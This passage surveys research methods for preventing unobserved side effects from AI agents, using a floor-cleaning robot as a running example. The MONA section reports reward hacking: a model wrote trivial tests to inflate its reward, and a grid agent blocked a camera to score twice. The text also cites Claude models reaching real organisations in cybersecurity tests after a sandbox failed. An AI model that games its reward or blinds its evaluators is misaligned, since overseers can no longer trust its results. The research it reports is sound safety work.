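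The method can be too cautious, because it rules out any policy with even a small chance of changing a forbidden feature. If the risk of seepage were 0.1%, fast cleaning would be worth 10 − 0.03 = 9.97, but the robot would still clean slowly and get 8. If most actions had some tiny chance of damaging something, the robot might have no permitted way to do its task.

### Changing the environment

A person who knows about a risk can protect the thing at risk and leave the agent alone. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, call this *environment shaping*. The agent shows the person a few examples of how it does its task. The person estimates the harm and picks the change with the greatest benefit, where

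benefit = harm before the change − harm after it − cost of the change.

The agent then plans its task again in the altered environment. If it can no longer do the task well enough, the person undoes the change and tries another.

In the box-pushing task, where the agent could dirty a rug or knock over a vase, the person could choose among 24 changes, such as covering the rug or moving the vase to a corner. After at most five examples of the agent's behaviour, the person found one that prevented all the harm without altering the agent's route. This worked even when every route would otherwise have done some damage. Approving or rejecting the agent's actions didn't prevent the harm, because the agent again lacked the feature for the surface and ignored feedback that would have slowed its task.

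In a survey by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 74% of 180 respondents were willing to put down a protective sheet for a household robot. For a self-driving car, 92.5% of another 180 were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. Of those who were willing, about 64% would pay $10 for the sheet and 62% would pay $50 for the sensor. The purchases were hypothetical, so the answers may overstate what people would do.

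Shaping suits effects that nobody observes, because a barrier works whether or not anyone watches. Suppose that sealing the floor reduces total value by 40 but stops the solvent from getting through, so fast cleaning is worth 10 in every room. If the robot would otherwise have cleaned slowly, sealing makes up for that loss after 20 cleanings. If it would otherwise have kept cleaning fast, at a true value of 4, sealing makes up for the loss after seven.

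Somebody still has to know that there is something to protect. An evaluator who has never thought about the flat below would not pay to seal the floor. But some barriers also stop harm that nobody predicted. A sealed floor keeps out any liquid, even if its maker has changed the recipe. In the cybersecurity tests where Claude models attacked real organisations, a working block on internet access would have protected those organisations whatever the models believed about their surroundings. The evaluators wrongly thought they had such a block, so developers also need to test their barriers.

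Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a permanent change can cause new side effects, hinder the agent's later tasks or get in the way of other agents. Some changes also require skills that the user lacks. For instance, a badly sealed floor might trap water and rot the boards, another effect that nobody observes.

### Approving one step at a time

Besides trying to find or prevent damage, developers can remove an agent's reason to arrange hidden damage. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for agents that work in many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards when it reinforces a step, so an agent can gain by taking one step that blinds the evaluator and a later step that benefits from it.

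MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", leaves out the later rewards. It trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is the evaluator's own forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn plans that take many steps, but only if the evaluator expects each step to help.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were much better. In another experiment,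 an agent in a grid learned under ordinary training to block a camera and then score twice for a task it should have done once. MONA prevented this too.

MONA can limit harm from an effect that nobody sees, but only if the evaluator predicts the effect. In the example of the floor robot that learned to wipe away the pale mark left by seepage, suppose the evaluator knows about the 20% risk and so values fast cleaning at 4 and slow cleaning at 8. Under MONA, they give these scores when the robot chooses its method. Wiping the skirting board afterwards can't raise the score for that choice, so the robot cleans slowly. But if the evaluator thinks the risk is 5%, they give fast cleaning 8.5, and the robot ruins ceilings by accident, as it would under ordinary RLHF.

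Farquhar and colleagues also point out that MONA doesn't prevent an agent from misleading the evaluator within a single step. If the robot treated fast cleaning and wiping as one action, the evaluator could still approve the combined action because it looked good.

MONA also conflicts with some of the measures that make effects visible. The approval must not depend on what happened after the action, because the agent would then have a reason to influence those results again. Farquhar and colleagues found that linking approval to outcomes could bring the original problem back. Evaluators therefore can't lower the approval of a particular cleaning when a neighbour complains about it, but they could use inspections and complaints to make better forecasts about future cleanings.

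MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that its evaluators fail to recognise. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a mistake and later judged brilliant. An agent trained on the experts' approval would have had no incentive to play it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because those systems were not dangerous enough to justify the loss.

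### Penalties for leaving people misinformed

An agent can do harm by changing what people believe. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) define an *epistemic side effect* as a change to someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's task didn't call for. If a robot moves the plates to another cupboard while nobody is looking, the plates are unharmed, but their owner now has a false belief about where they are.

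The researchers give the robot an extra reward at the end of its task, proportional to

V(h, s),

which is how well the person can be expected to do afterwards. Here s is the true state in which the robot leaves the world, and h is everything that the person has observed. The person chooses what to do based on h, while the results depend on s. Unlike in RLHF, a false impression earns nothing by itself, and it loses reward if it leads the person to act badly.

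They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks a meal and leaves. Then a person comes in who didn't watch the robot and can't see into closed cupboards. The table shows the person's extra loss under three ways of training the robot.

| Situation | Task reward only | Extra reward, assuming that the person sees everything | Extra reward, based on what the person sees |
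|---|---|---|---|
| The person needs the dishes | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| The person needs the utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The person needs the dishes but checks only one cupboard | Task fails | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| A cupboard contains expired food | −8 | −8 | 0 |

With only its task reward, the robot put everything in the nearer cupboard to save time. It also knocked over the warning sign, so the person slipped. The robot trained with V(h, s) took 4 extra units of time to put everything back where the person expected to find it, and 2 more to walk around the sign.

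In the last situation, the person would have seen the food through the open cupboard door, eaten it and become ill. The robot closed the cupboard, which protected the person by keeping them unaware of the food, but they could still find it another day.

The method needs a lot of information. The robot in the kitchen sees everything, and the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand. An earlier version of the work, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), suggests that the robot could estimate these policies by simulating a person with various possible goals, if it knows what the person can observe. The method also penalises a false belief only if the belief makes the person do worse.

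If the floor robot could perceive the pale mark and knew what it meant to the evaluator, this reward would discourage it from wiping the mark away, because without the mark the evaluator would keep choosing fast cleaning and more ceilings would be damaged. But a robot that perceives only its position and cleaning method can't calculate this loss or warn anyone about a leak it doesn't know about. For an effect that neither party observes, this approach offers at most a reason to leave known warning signs in place.

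### Penalising change in general

Another idea is to penalise an agent for changing the world at all, beyond what its task requires, so that nobody has to list the things worth protecting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the general form:

reward = task reward − λ × (distance from a baseline).

The baseline is usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets how strongly to penalise the difference. The best-known proposals measure the distance differently:

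- *Relative reachability* measures how many states the agent can no longer reach. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it carries a penalty.
- *Attainable utility preservation* gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and measures how much its ability to achieve them has changed.

Neither measure requires human feedback about vases or ceilings, but the agent has to calculate both from its own representation of the world. The floor robot represents only its position, its cleaning method and which floors are clean. After a leak, it can still reach the same positions and clean the same floors, so relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. If its auxiliary goals are to reach its charger and to tidy the hall, it can do both as well as before, so attainable utility preservation also gives zero.

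The result changes only if the leak affects something the robot tracks. Suppose the water short-circuits the building's wiring and the charger stops working. The robot can now reach fewer states and can no longer recharge, so both measures register the damage. If the robot could predict the short circuit, it would have a reason to avoid fast cleaning. But the size of the penalty would depend on the charger, not on what the ceiling was worth to the neighbour.

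In an essay for the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, Schimpf and Fluri compare these two measures with a third, *future tasks*, which rewards an agent for remaining able to do other jobs later. They argue that all three assume the agent can observe the complete state of the world. Attainable utility preservation is a partial exception, because the agent only has to learn how well it can achieve its auxiliary goals, and it may be able to do this from incomplete observations. That makes the measure easier to use when the agent can't observe everything, but it doesn't make the robot aware of the ceiling. The essay includes no experiments.

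Penalising an action for damage that appears later is also difficult, because the agent has to predict what will happen both with the action and without it. Schimpf and Fluri argue that small errors in these predictions build up over time. The problem is worst for future tasks, because the agent has to keep simulating a world in which it was never switched on.

This sort of caution can make the agent do too little. Lindner and colleagues note that in a world where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, almost anything the agent does moves the world far from the baseline. If λ is high, the agent stays still, and if λ is low, it may do serious damage. Staying still can also be dangerous, for example when the agent is driving on a motorway. One suggested remedy is to describe the world in broader terms, so that trivial changes don't count. The floor robot might then track only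 whether the building is sound, but it would still need some way to learn that the ceiling below is unsound.
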